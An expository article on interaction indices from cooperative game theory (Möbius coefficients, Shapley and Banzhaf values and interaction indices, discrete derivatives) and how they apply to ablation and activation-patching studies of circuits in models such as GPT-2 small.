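# Interaction indices for attributing neural network behaviour to combinations of components

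## Circuits as cooperative games: components, coalitions and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. The standard experiment is to disable a part and measure how much the behaviour changes. Parts often compensate for each other or depend on each other, and then the effect of disabling two together differs from the sum of their separate effects. An interaction index uses the results of many such experiments to give each group of parts a single score for this difference. Several indices are in use, most of them from cooperative game theory, and they can give the same group different scores, sometimes with opposite signs.

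Suppose that disabling either of two attention heads, which are parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, changes almost nothing, but disabling both destroys the behaviour. A large positive score for the pair would reflect the size of the joint damage, while a negative score would reflect that each head adds almost nothing when the other is working.

A milder version of this case occurs in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Disabling all three reduced measured performance by only 5%, because other heads then did the copying. The researchers called eight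 of these "backup name movers". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled the two groups separately and together, and measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". This margin was 2.57 in the intact model. Disabling the three name movers lowered it by 0.28 and disabling the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but disabling all eleven lowered it by 1.30.

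If we start from the undamaged model and disable both groups, the loss is 0.72 greater than the sum of the losses from disabling each group alone, so their score is +0.72. If we start with all eleven heads disabled, restoring the name movers alone gains 1.00, restoring the backups alone gains 1.02, and restoring both gains 1.30. The joint gain is 0.72 less than the sum of the separate gains, so the score is −0.72. Both calculations are correct and use the same four measurements. Gong and colleagues use the first method. Most game-theoretic indices start from sets of working parts and give redundancy a negative score.

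### Components, circuits and ablation

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the old ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each word or word-piece has its own running list, and each layer adds its output to that list. Some layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. Others, the MLP layers, consist of neurons and process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

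A component is any part of the network that the analyst treats as one unit. It may be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons that a separate training procedure has identified. A circuit is a set of components said to carry out a particular behaviour together.

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a reference value and letting the rest of the network run. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares this to removing a gene to learn what it does, as biologists do in a genetic knockout. The simplest reference value is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. They instead used the component's mean activation over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which keeps the information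 that a name is present but removes which name it is. A third option is the component's activation on a single other input. The choice of reference value can change the measured effects considerably.

Ablating one component at a time misleads in other models too. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that read both images and text, focusing on the heads that favour the answer expected from general knowledge over the one in the picture. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads. Of the predictions that flipped when all 21 were ablated, 85.5% did not flip under any single ablation. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Some of this may come from measuring only whether the answer flipped. Single ablations did move the underlying margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and small contributions that merely add up would also look like a pure group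 effect under this measure.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Ablating the top five heads in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability. In the four models where those five mattered on their own, the damage from ablating them plus the damage from ablating the rest of their surrounding group was well over the damage from ablating the whole group. The paper describes the two parts as overlapping, but overlap between ablation effects is close to the opposite of redundancy between components. If losing either part already does much of the harm, the parts are more like steps that are both required than backups for each other.

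### The value function

All of these experiments can be described in the same way. Let N be the set of n components under study. A coalition S is the subset of N that the analyst leaves intact while ablating the rest, and the value function v(S) is the behaviour measured in that state. In game theory, the components would be players and v(S) would be the payoff the players in S can secure together.

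An invented circuit for the Mary-and-John task has three heads. Head C determines which name to copy. Heads A and B each read C's output and copy that name to the end of the sentence, and either copy alone brings the margin to its full value of 6. If C is missing, or if A and B are both missing, the margin is 0. Computing the value function requires running the network in eight settings, one per coalition, and averaging the margin over many prompts in each.

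| Heads left intact | v(S) | Möbius coefficient m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 |
| B, C | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 6 | −6 |

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) gives a real example of a three-player game. The players are the input channels of a single attention head: the query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. The channels in a coalition get activations from the normal prompt, and the others get activations from a corrupted one.

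Larger games are more common. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses as players the attention heads in a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Its v(S) is the model's accuracy on history questions when the heads in those layers that are not in S output zero. Heads in all other layers keep working, so v(∅) is the accuracy of a mostly intact network. Wang and colleagues measured something different, because they knocked out every attention head outside the circuit they were testing. Their v(∅) is therefore the score of a network with all its attention heads knocked out.

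The number of coalitions doubles with every added component. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, so researchers measure the value function on a small fraction of them and hope that these are representative. Wang and colleagues first checked a single coalition, the whole circuit, and found that it reached 87% of the full model's margin. They then removed further sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting margins. The two stayed close for randomly chosen sets, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed by up to 3.09, against an original margin of 3.56. A circuit can therefore match the model on the reported coalition but differ greatly from it on others.

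### Möbius coefficients and unanimity games

The table of v(S) mixes together what a coalition does as a whole and what its smaller parts already do. The Möbius coefficient, which economists call the Harsanyi dividend, separates the two. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The interaction between heads A and C is v(AC) − v(A) − v(C) + v(∅) = 6. The interaction among all three heads is v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅) = 6 − 0 − 6 − 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −6. The circuit has two routes, A with C and B with C, and each gives a value of 6. The −6 cancels the double count when all three heads are present.

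Each coefficient belongs to an elementary game. The unanimity game on a set R, written u_R, has the value 1 if every member of R is present and 0 otherwise, like a logical AND. Any value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games with the Möbius coefficients as weights:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq N} m(R)\, u_R(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} m(R)$$

The weights are unique because they can be solved for one at a time, in order of coalition size. The value of the empty coalition determines m(∅), the value of each single component then determines its coefficient, the value of each pair determines the pair's coefficient, and so on, with one new unknown at each step. The three-head circuit can therefore be written only as 6u_AC + 6u_BC − 6u_ABC.

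A Möbius coefficient is a score for a group, but it doesn't settle the opening question. The redundant pair A and B has a coefficient of 0 because neither head has any effect, alone or together, when C is ablated. Their redundancy appears only in the triple's coefficient of −6, so an analyst who wants a score for the pair has to decide how much of the −6 to assign to it.

### Scores for single components

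The same kind of decision arises for single components, where the theory is much more settled. Suppose the analyst starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of component i is the average gain in v at the moment when i comes back, over all n! orders. Grouping the orders by which components came back before i gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

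Three heads can be restored in six orders. Restoring A raises the margin only if C is already back and B is not, which happens in one order (C, A, B). The gain is 6, so A's Shapley value is 6/6 = 1, and B's is the same. Restoring C raises the margin by 6 whenever A or B is already back, which happens in four orders, so C's value is 24/6 = 4.

The Banzhaf value drops the orders and averages the same gains over all coalitions of the other components, with equal weight:

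$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The other components can form four coalitions (none, B, C, and B with C), and adding A to them gives gains of 0, 0, 6 and 0, an average of 1.5. The rule comes from the study of voting, where it depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome (*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*).

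| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when ablated alone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain when restored alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values weight the states of the network differently. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so nearly intact and nearly empty networks affect it substantially. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. Most coalitions of a large set contain about half its members, so the Banzhaf value mostly reflects networks with about half of their components ablated.

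### From lesion studies to Shapley values

The use of Shapley values for parts of neural networks dates back to at least 2004, when Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues published *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. They used Shapley values to work out from lesion experiments which elements of a real or simulated nervous system contribute to a function. They applied the method to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and to experiments that switched off regions of cats' brains by cooling them.

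Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended the approach to gene knockouts and used Möbius coefficients alongside Shapley values. For five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, they measured 21 of the 32 possible combinations and estimated the other 11 with a statistical model. After they pruned the small coefficients, every remaining term contained the gene RAD18, which has the same role as head C above. The term for RAD18 and REV3 accounted for 0.26 of normal repair, and the term for RAD18 and RAD24 for 0.17.

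Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show how far single-ablation scores and Shapley values can diverge. They evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Ablating neuron 0 alone had almost no effect on the game score, but that neuron had the highest Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 random orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations give biased results. This seems too strong, because a single ablation correctly measures what the intact network loses, while the Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over many networks that are already badly damaged. A researcher may have good reason to care about either.

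The 2004 method also covered interactions. It scores a pair by taking the Shapley value of the two elements merged into one and subtracting each element's value when the other is permanently ablated. For heads A and B this gives 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, which suggests redundancy. Kaufman and colleagues note that *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) had already provided a more general measure.

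### Four axioms, and where they stop

The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, that is, conditions that a reasonable score ought to meet:

- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Averaging scores over prompts then gives the same result as scoring the average.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
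- Dummy: a component that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference between the intact and the fully ablated state.

Lloyd Shapley's original 1953 version has three axioms because the first combines efficiency with the dummy condition. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces this version.

Exactly one rule for scoring single components satisfies the four conditions. By linearity, we only need to score the unanimity games. In the game u_R, components outside R are dummies and get zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores sum to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|R|. A component's Shapley value is then the sum of its equal shares of the Möbius coefficients of all coalitions that contain it, which for A is 6/2 − 6/3 = 1.

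The Banzhaf value meets the first three conditions but fails efficiency, as the sum of 7.5 in the table shows. Its advantage is that merging A and B into a single unit preserves their combined Banzhaf value of 3. The merged unit's Shapley value is also 3, but the separate Shapley values sum to 2.

When an explanation scores pairs as well as single components, all four axioms carry over naturally, but they no longer single out one rule, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) emphasise in *Faith-Shap*. In the unanimity game on A, B and C, for example, symmetry requires the three single heads to share one score x and the three pairs to share one score y. Efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 1, and nothing else constrains x and y.

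In the three-head circuit this game has weight −6, and it is the only one that affects the score of the pair A and B, so the pair's score is −6y. The score is −2 if the pairs receive all the credit (y = 1/3), 0 if the single heads receive all of it (y = 0), and +2 if the single heads receive more than the total and the pairs receive negative credit (x = 2/3, y = −1/3). All three rules satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, so the axioms that determine the Shapley value of a single head do not determine even the sign of the score for two redundant heads. A unique interaction index requires a further condition, and some indices also give up efficiency.

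## What an interaction between two components is, and how it depends on the rest of the network

Measuring an interaction between two components takes four runs of the network: one with both intact, two with one of them ablated, and one with both ablated. The state of every other component stays the same across the four runs. The set T of other components that the analyst leaves intact is the context. The interaction between components i and j in context T is their discrete derivative:

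$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = \bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The interaction between components i and j is the gain from restoring i when j is intact, minus the gain when j is ablated. Swapping i and j gives the same value. A positive value means that each component contributes more when the other is intact (synergy), and a negative value means that each contributes less (redundancy). The value is zero if the two effects are additive.

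| Components intact | AND gate | OR gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| j only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discrete derivative | +1 | −1 | 0 |

For a larger group, the same subtraction happens again. The derivative for i, j and k is the interaction between i and j with k intact, minus their interaction with k ablated. In general, for a group S and a context T that does not overlap with it,

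$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

### The same pair in different contexts

Suppose heads D, E and F each send one unit of input to a neuron. The neuron's output is 0 for a total input of up to 1, rises to 1 as the input goes from 1 to 2, and stays at 1 after that. With F ablated, the neuron outputs 1 only if both D and E are intact, so they form an AND gate with a derivative of +1. With F intact, either D or E is enough to bring the output to 1, so they form an OR gate with a derivative of −1. The derivative for all three heads is the value with F intact minus the value with F ablated, which is −1 − 1 = −2.

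In the three-head circuit of the previous section, where A and B each copy the name that C selects, the interactions appear and disappear without changing sign. The derivative for A and B is 0 when C is ablated and −6 when C is intact. The derivative for A and C is +6 when B is ablated but 0 when B is intact, because B can then copy the name without A. A and C therefore depend on each other only when B is ablated. In a circuit of 26 heads, each pair has about 17 million contexts, because each of the other 24 heads can be intact or ablated.

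Möbius coefficients connect these values:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} m(S \cup R)$$

If all other components are ablated, the derivative is the Möbius coefficient of S, because only that term remains. If all other components are intact, the derivative is the sum of the coefficients of all groups that contain S. For A and B, that sum is 0 − 6 = −6.

An interaction index has to reduce all these values to one. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the general result that any index satisfying linearity and the dummy axiom scores a group by a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, so indices differ only in their weights. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, for example, are averages over contexts.

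This explains why different rules gave the redundant heads A and B scores of −2, 0 and +2. The rules put weights of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 on the context in which C is intact, where the derivative is −6. An index that takes a true average, with no negative weights, cannot give this pair a positive score, because the pair's derivative is not positive in any context.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually measure a component's effect at one of two extremes, with nearly everything else in the network intact or nearly everything else disrupted. The usual method is activation patching, which uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs in some way that matters for it. Noising inserts activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising inserts activations from the clean prompt into a run on the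 corrupted prompt, to find what restores it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warned that noising and denoising are not symmetric, and used AND and OR gates to explain why. If the output needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), noising only one does nothing, but denoising either one restores the output. A researcher who patches one component at a time therefore finds the inputs of AND gates by noising and the inputs of OR gates by denoising.

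For a circuit of just these two components, the noising effect of i is v({i,j}) − v({j}) and the denoising effect is v({i}) − v(∅). Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the discrete derivative, which is 1 − 0 = +1 for the AND gate and 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggested that heads working in series behave like AND gates and backup heads like OR gates. Wang and colleagues had already used two parallel routes joined by an OR to show how a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. Real backups only partly behave like OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' 2023 work on the "Hydra effect", in which backups compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising one component still had some effect.

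Denoising also differs from leaving a component intact while ablating everything else. In the guide's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its recorded activation already includes the head's contribution. If the analyst instead ablates the head and lets the neuron compute its own activation, the model no longer produces "Prize". Similarly, head A in the three-head circuit has a value of v({A}) = 0 on its own, but inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run would give the full margin of 6. The effect of denoising a late component thus includes the contributions of earlier components, and it can be much larger than the late component's effect in the empty context.

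Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the gate picture to find and classify connections between components. They search once with noising and once with denoising. A connection found only with noising counts as an input to an AND gate, one found only with denoising as an input to an OR gate, and one found with both as additive.

These labels were tested in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task by removing one or two inputs to the same component. At AND gates, removing a second input added little damage, while at OR gates, removing just one input did little. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. The labels also help explain why searches that use only noising return different circuits on different runs. One input is enough to keep an OR gate working,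 so the search order or starting values can determine which input stays in the circuit.

This sorting is cruder than the discrete derivative because it depends on a cut-off. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections get the AND label. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits roughly the same size to limit this mislabelling.

### The interaction between a component and everything else

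*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaced the choice between gates with a measured quantity. Its terms come from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. For any component M, the bypass is the route that avoids M. Information can always reach later layers this way, because each layer adds its output to the transformer's running list of numbers.

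This makes a game with two players, M and its bypass, in which each player carries either clean or corrupted activations:

- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from making M clean when the bypass is corrupted. Denoising measures it.
- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from making M corrupted when the bypass is clean. Noising measures it.
- The interaction (INT) is the difference between them, so NIE = PIE + INT.

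INT is the discrete derivative of M and the bypass, with the same sign, so M's score in the standard noising experiment always includes this interaction.

The paper also proves what determines the size of INT. Let δ_M be the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the corresponding difference for the bypass. Let g(p, q) be the measured behaviour when M has moved a fraction p of the way from its corrupted to its clean value and the bypass has moved a fraction q. Then

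$$\text{INT} = g(1,1) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial p\,\partial q}\,dp\,dq = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

H̄ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour with respect to the running list, averaged over the region between the four runs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the discrete derivative as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative, and here it is exactly the average of an ordinary second derivative. So |INT| is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the region.

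The neuron with three inputs illustrates the formula. Its response curve first bends upwards, which makes inputs synergistic, and then bends downwards as it saturates, which makes them redundant. Restoring F moves D and E from the first bend to the second, so they change from synergistic to redundant.

INT is zero if the later layers respond linearly between the four runs, or if changing the prompt leaves either M or the bypass unchanged. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads of GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted activations, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

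The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how closely noising and denoising agree. The researchers ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where a correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
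| Mary and John, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | 0.603 |
| Later year in a date range, start year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, all names replaced by three unrelated ones | 0.509 |

For the Mary-and-John task with unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. High agreement doesn't make a prompt better. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, although one of them ranked second with unrelated names. This is probably because a sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda had noted more generally that patching only traces the difference between the two prompts.

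Some networks used to test circuit-finding methods have almost no interactions of this kind. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer. It stores each variable in its own part of the running list, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in a benchmark collection, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on such programs and fail on a trained model.

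### Noising and denoising in the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues identified seven groups among the circuit's 26 heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Previous-token heads and induction heads together provide a second route to the same information. Previous-token heads record at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and induction heads match the second "John" to that record.

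S-Inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject of the sentence) carry the information to the last word, where it steers attention away from "John". The name movers, or their backups, then copy "Mary". Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The table shows the change in the margin for one head from each group, where L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

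| Group (number of heads) | Example | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Duplicate-token (3) | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Induction (4) | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-Inhibition (4) | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Name mover (3) | L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name mover (8) | L10H10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
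| Negative name mover (2) | L10H7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294. The effect of another name mover, L9H6, changes sign. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the margin by 1.085, but corrupting it in a clean run also raises the margin, by 0.473. Part of the large denoising effects must come from earlier heads, since a name mover's clean activation contains the name they helped to select. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports the same pattern from a separate denoising experiment, in which L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 have the largest positive effects and L10H7 has a strongly negative one.

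Denoising and noising each miss a different part of the circuit. Denoising ranks only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads among the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. In denoising, restoring a signal to avoid "John" has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt contains neither a repeated name nor "Mary". Noising ranks the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 15 and 128, whereas denoising ranks them between 4 and 12. These figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs exceeded the size of its mean.

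INT also doesn't identify which other components a head interacts with, because it treats them all as one player. In the three-head circuit, the corresponding derivative between A and the pair B and C is v(ABC) − v(BC) − v(A) + v(∅) = 6 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 0, because A's dependence on C and its redundancy with B cancel.

### Interactions between particular heads

To separate the partners, Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse what happens when they noise several components at once. The damage from ablating a set K is the sum of the single damages plus a cross-interaction, xINT, for every group of two or more components in K:

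$$v(N) - v(N \setminus K) = \sum_{i \in K}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] + \sum_{S \subseteq K,\ |S| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(S)$$

In the notation used here,

$$\text{xINT}(S) = (-1)^{|S|+1}\,\Delta_S v(N \setminus S)$$

This is the discrete derivative with everything outside S intact, but with the opposite sign when S has an even number of components. Ablating A, B and C together does 6 units of damage, which is 6 from ablating C alone, plus 6 for the pair A and B, minus 6 for the triple. The pair and triple terms can't be calculated from single ablations.

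For a pair, xINT is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, so a negative value means synergy. The paper also uses INT, which has the opposite sign convention.

| Measure | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete derivative, INT | +1 | −1 |
| Joint damage minus summed damage, xINT of a pair | −1 | +1 |

The previous section's scores of +0.72 and −0.72 for the name movers and their backups differ only in this convention. That game had two players, so it had only one context.

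The labels in published work are less reliable than the numbers. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies sprays of particles. Ablating two of its heads together lowered the output by 0.732, while the separate losses summed to 2.244. The paper calls this redundancy, but the discrete derivative is +1.512. Ablating at least one of the heads alone must lower the output by 1.122 or more, so ablating the other as well restores some of the lost output. If the two heads could replace each other, ablating both would lower the output by more than the sum of the separate losses. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which studies medical language models, uses the same labels and calls a joint effect above the sum "synergy".

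In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs had negative xINT, from −0.004 to −0.503, and therefore positive discrete derivatives. A chain should produce this sign, because a head that passes on a signal is less useful when the signal is missing. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also finds the circuit's strongest synergy between induction and S-Inhibition heads, using mean ablation and a different measure.

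The eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a negative name mover had negative discrete derivatives, as low as −0.630, but these heads are not substitutes for each other. The negative name mover depends on the S-Inhibition head for its full effect. Negative name mover L10H7 lowers the measured behaviour by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when S-Inhibition head L8H6 is ablated. An AND gate whose output lowers the measured behaviour has a derivative of −1, the same as an OR gate whose output raises it.

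Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) had almost the same effect whether or not the three main name movers were ablated, so their negative INT doesn't come from standing in for those heads. L10H2 acted more clearly as a backup, although its INT is only −0.07. Its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. The largest change was in L11H2, which lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 without the name movers.

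Pairwise measurements can also correct an account of a circuit based on tracing connections. In the date-range task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had described the first four MLP layers, numbered 0 to 3, mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. Layer 0 does show synergy with each of the other three. But ablating layer 1 lowers the model's score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107. Their discrete derivative is −0.216, so each partly makes up for the loss of the other.

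The same calculation works for whole groups of heads. Noising the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The full noising did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit was already noised, noising them as well raised the margin by 1.08, because they were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. The discrete derivative between the circuit and the remaining heads is the difference between these two effects, 1.08 − (−1.44) = +2.52.

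## The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices and their axioms

The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) both average a group's discrete derivatives over all contexts but weight the contexts differently.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, was probably the first to take such an average, which he called the "co-value" of a pair. Murofushi and Soneda, who studied decisions that depend on several criteria, reached the same formula in 1993. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit them with interpreting it as a measure of interaction. Roubens proposed a Banzhaf version in 1996, and Grabisch extended the Shapley version from pairs to groups of any size in 1997. Grabisch and Roubens published axioms for both indices in 1999.

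### Two ways to average over contexts

For a group S in a circuit of n components, the two indices are

$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

$$I_{\text{BII}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T)$$

When S is a single component, SII and BII are the Shapley and Banzhaf values. SII gives every context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size, while BII gives every context the same weight. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, describe these weightings as two ways of drawing a context at random. BII corresponds to drawing uniformly from all contexts, and SII to drawing a size uniformly and then a context uniformly from those of that size.

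The difference is large in a circuit of 26 heads. For any pair, between 0 and 24 of the other heads can be intact, and SII gives each of these 25 context sizes 4% of the weight. The single context in which all 24 are intact therefore gets 4% under SII, but only about 0.000006% under BII. Contexts with 8 to 16 of the other heads intact get 36% under SII and 94% under BII.

Owen's multilinear extension shows how the two indices are related. Suppose each component outside S stays intact with probability p, independently of the others. The average discrete derivative is then

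$$D_S(p) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} p^{\,|R|-|S|}\, m(R)$$

because the Möbius coefficient of R contributes only when all members of R outside S are intact. BII is the value of this curve at p = 1/2, and SII is its average over all p from 0 to 1.

For the redundant heads A and B in the three-head circuit, only the whole circuit's coefficient, −6, contributes to the interaction. The curve is therefore −6p, and both indices equal −3. The two indices are always equal for a pair when there is only one other component, because the curve is then a straight line. With two other components, they can even have opposite signs. For example, if a pair's derivative is +1 when the other two components are both intact or both ablated, and −1.5 when exactly one is intact, SII is +0.17 and BII is −0.25.

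Both indices can also hide an interaction by averaging. For the neuron that responds when at least two of its inputs D, E and F are intact, the curve for the pair D and E is 1 − 2p. Both indices give 0, although the pair interacts strongly both when F is intact (−1) and when it is not (+1). Marichal and Mathonet use the same game, as a majority vote among three people, to show that the sign of the interaction between two of them depends on how likely the third is to take part.

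### What linearity, dummy and symmetry leave open

Grabisch and Roubens showed how far the axioms narrow the choice of index. Linearity alone makes an index a weighted sum of the values v(T). Adding the dummy axiom makes it a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with one weight for each context. Adding symmetry makes each weight depend only on the sizes of the group, the context and the circuit. Game theorists call an index of this form cardinal, after the term for a set's size, cardinality.

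Their dummy axiom defines a dummy as any component that adds the same amount, zero or not, to every coalition. The axiom requires the dummy's own score to equal that amount and every group that combines it with other components to score zero.

A small game shows why this leads to discrete derivatives. The value is 1 for a coalition T that does not contain component i and for T with i added, and 0 for every other coalition. Component i makes no difference, so any group S that contains i must score zero, which means the weights on these two coalitions must cancel. The weight therefore changes sign, but not size, whenever a member of S joins the coalition, which matches the pattern of plus and minus signs in the discrete derivative.

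For a pair in a circuit of 26 heads, 25 constants remain free, one for each context size. They may be negative, and for pairs they need not sum to 1.

Linearity lets an analyst average scores over prompts, and it makes the scores for separate outputs consistent with the scores for any weighted sum of them. This is useful for work such as *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025), which uses Shapley values to attribute thousands of output pixels, tokens or logits to units inside a network. However, averaging can make synergy on some prompts cancel redundancy on others.

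The dummy axiom is hard to reject, since a head whose effect simply adds to everything else does not interact with anything.

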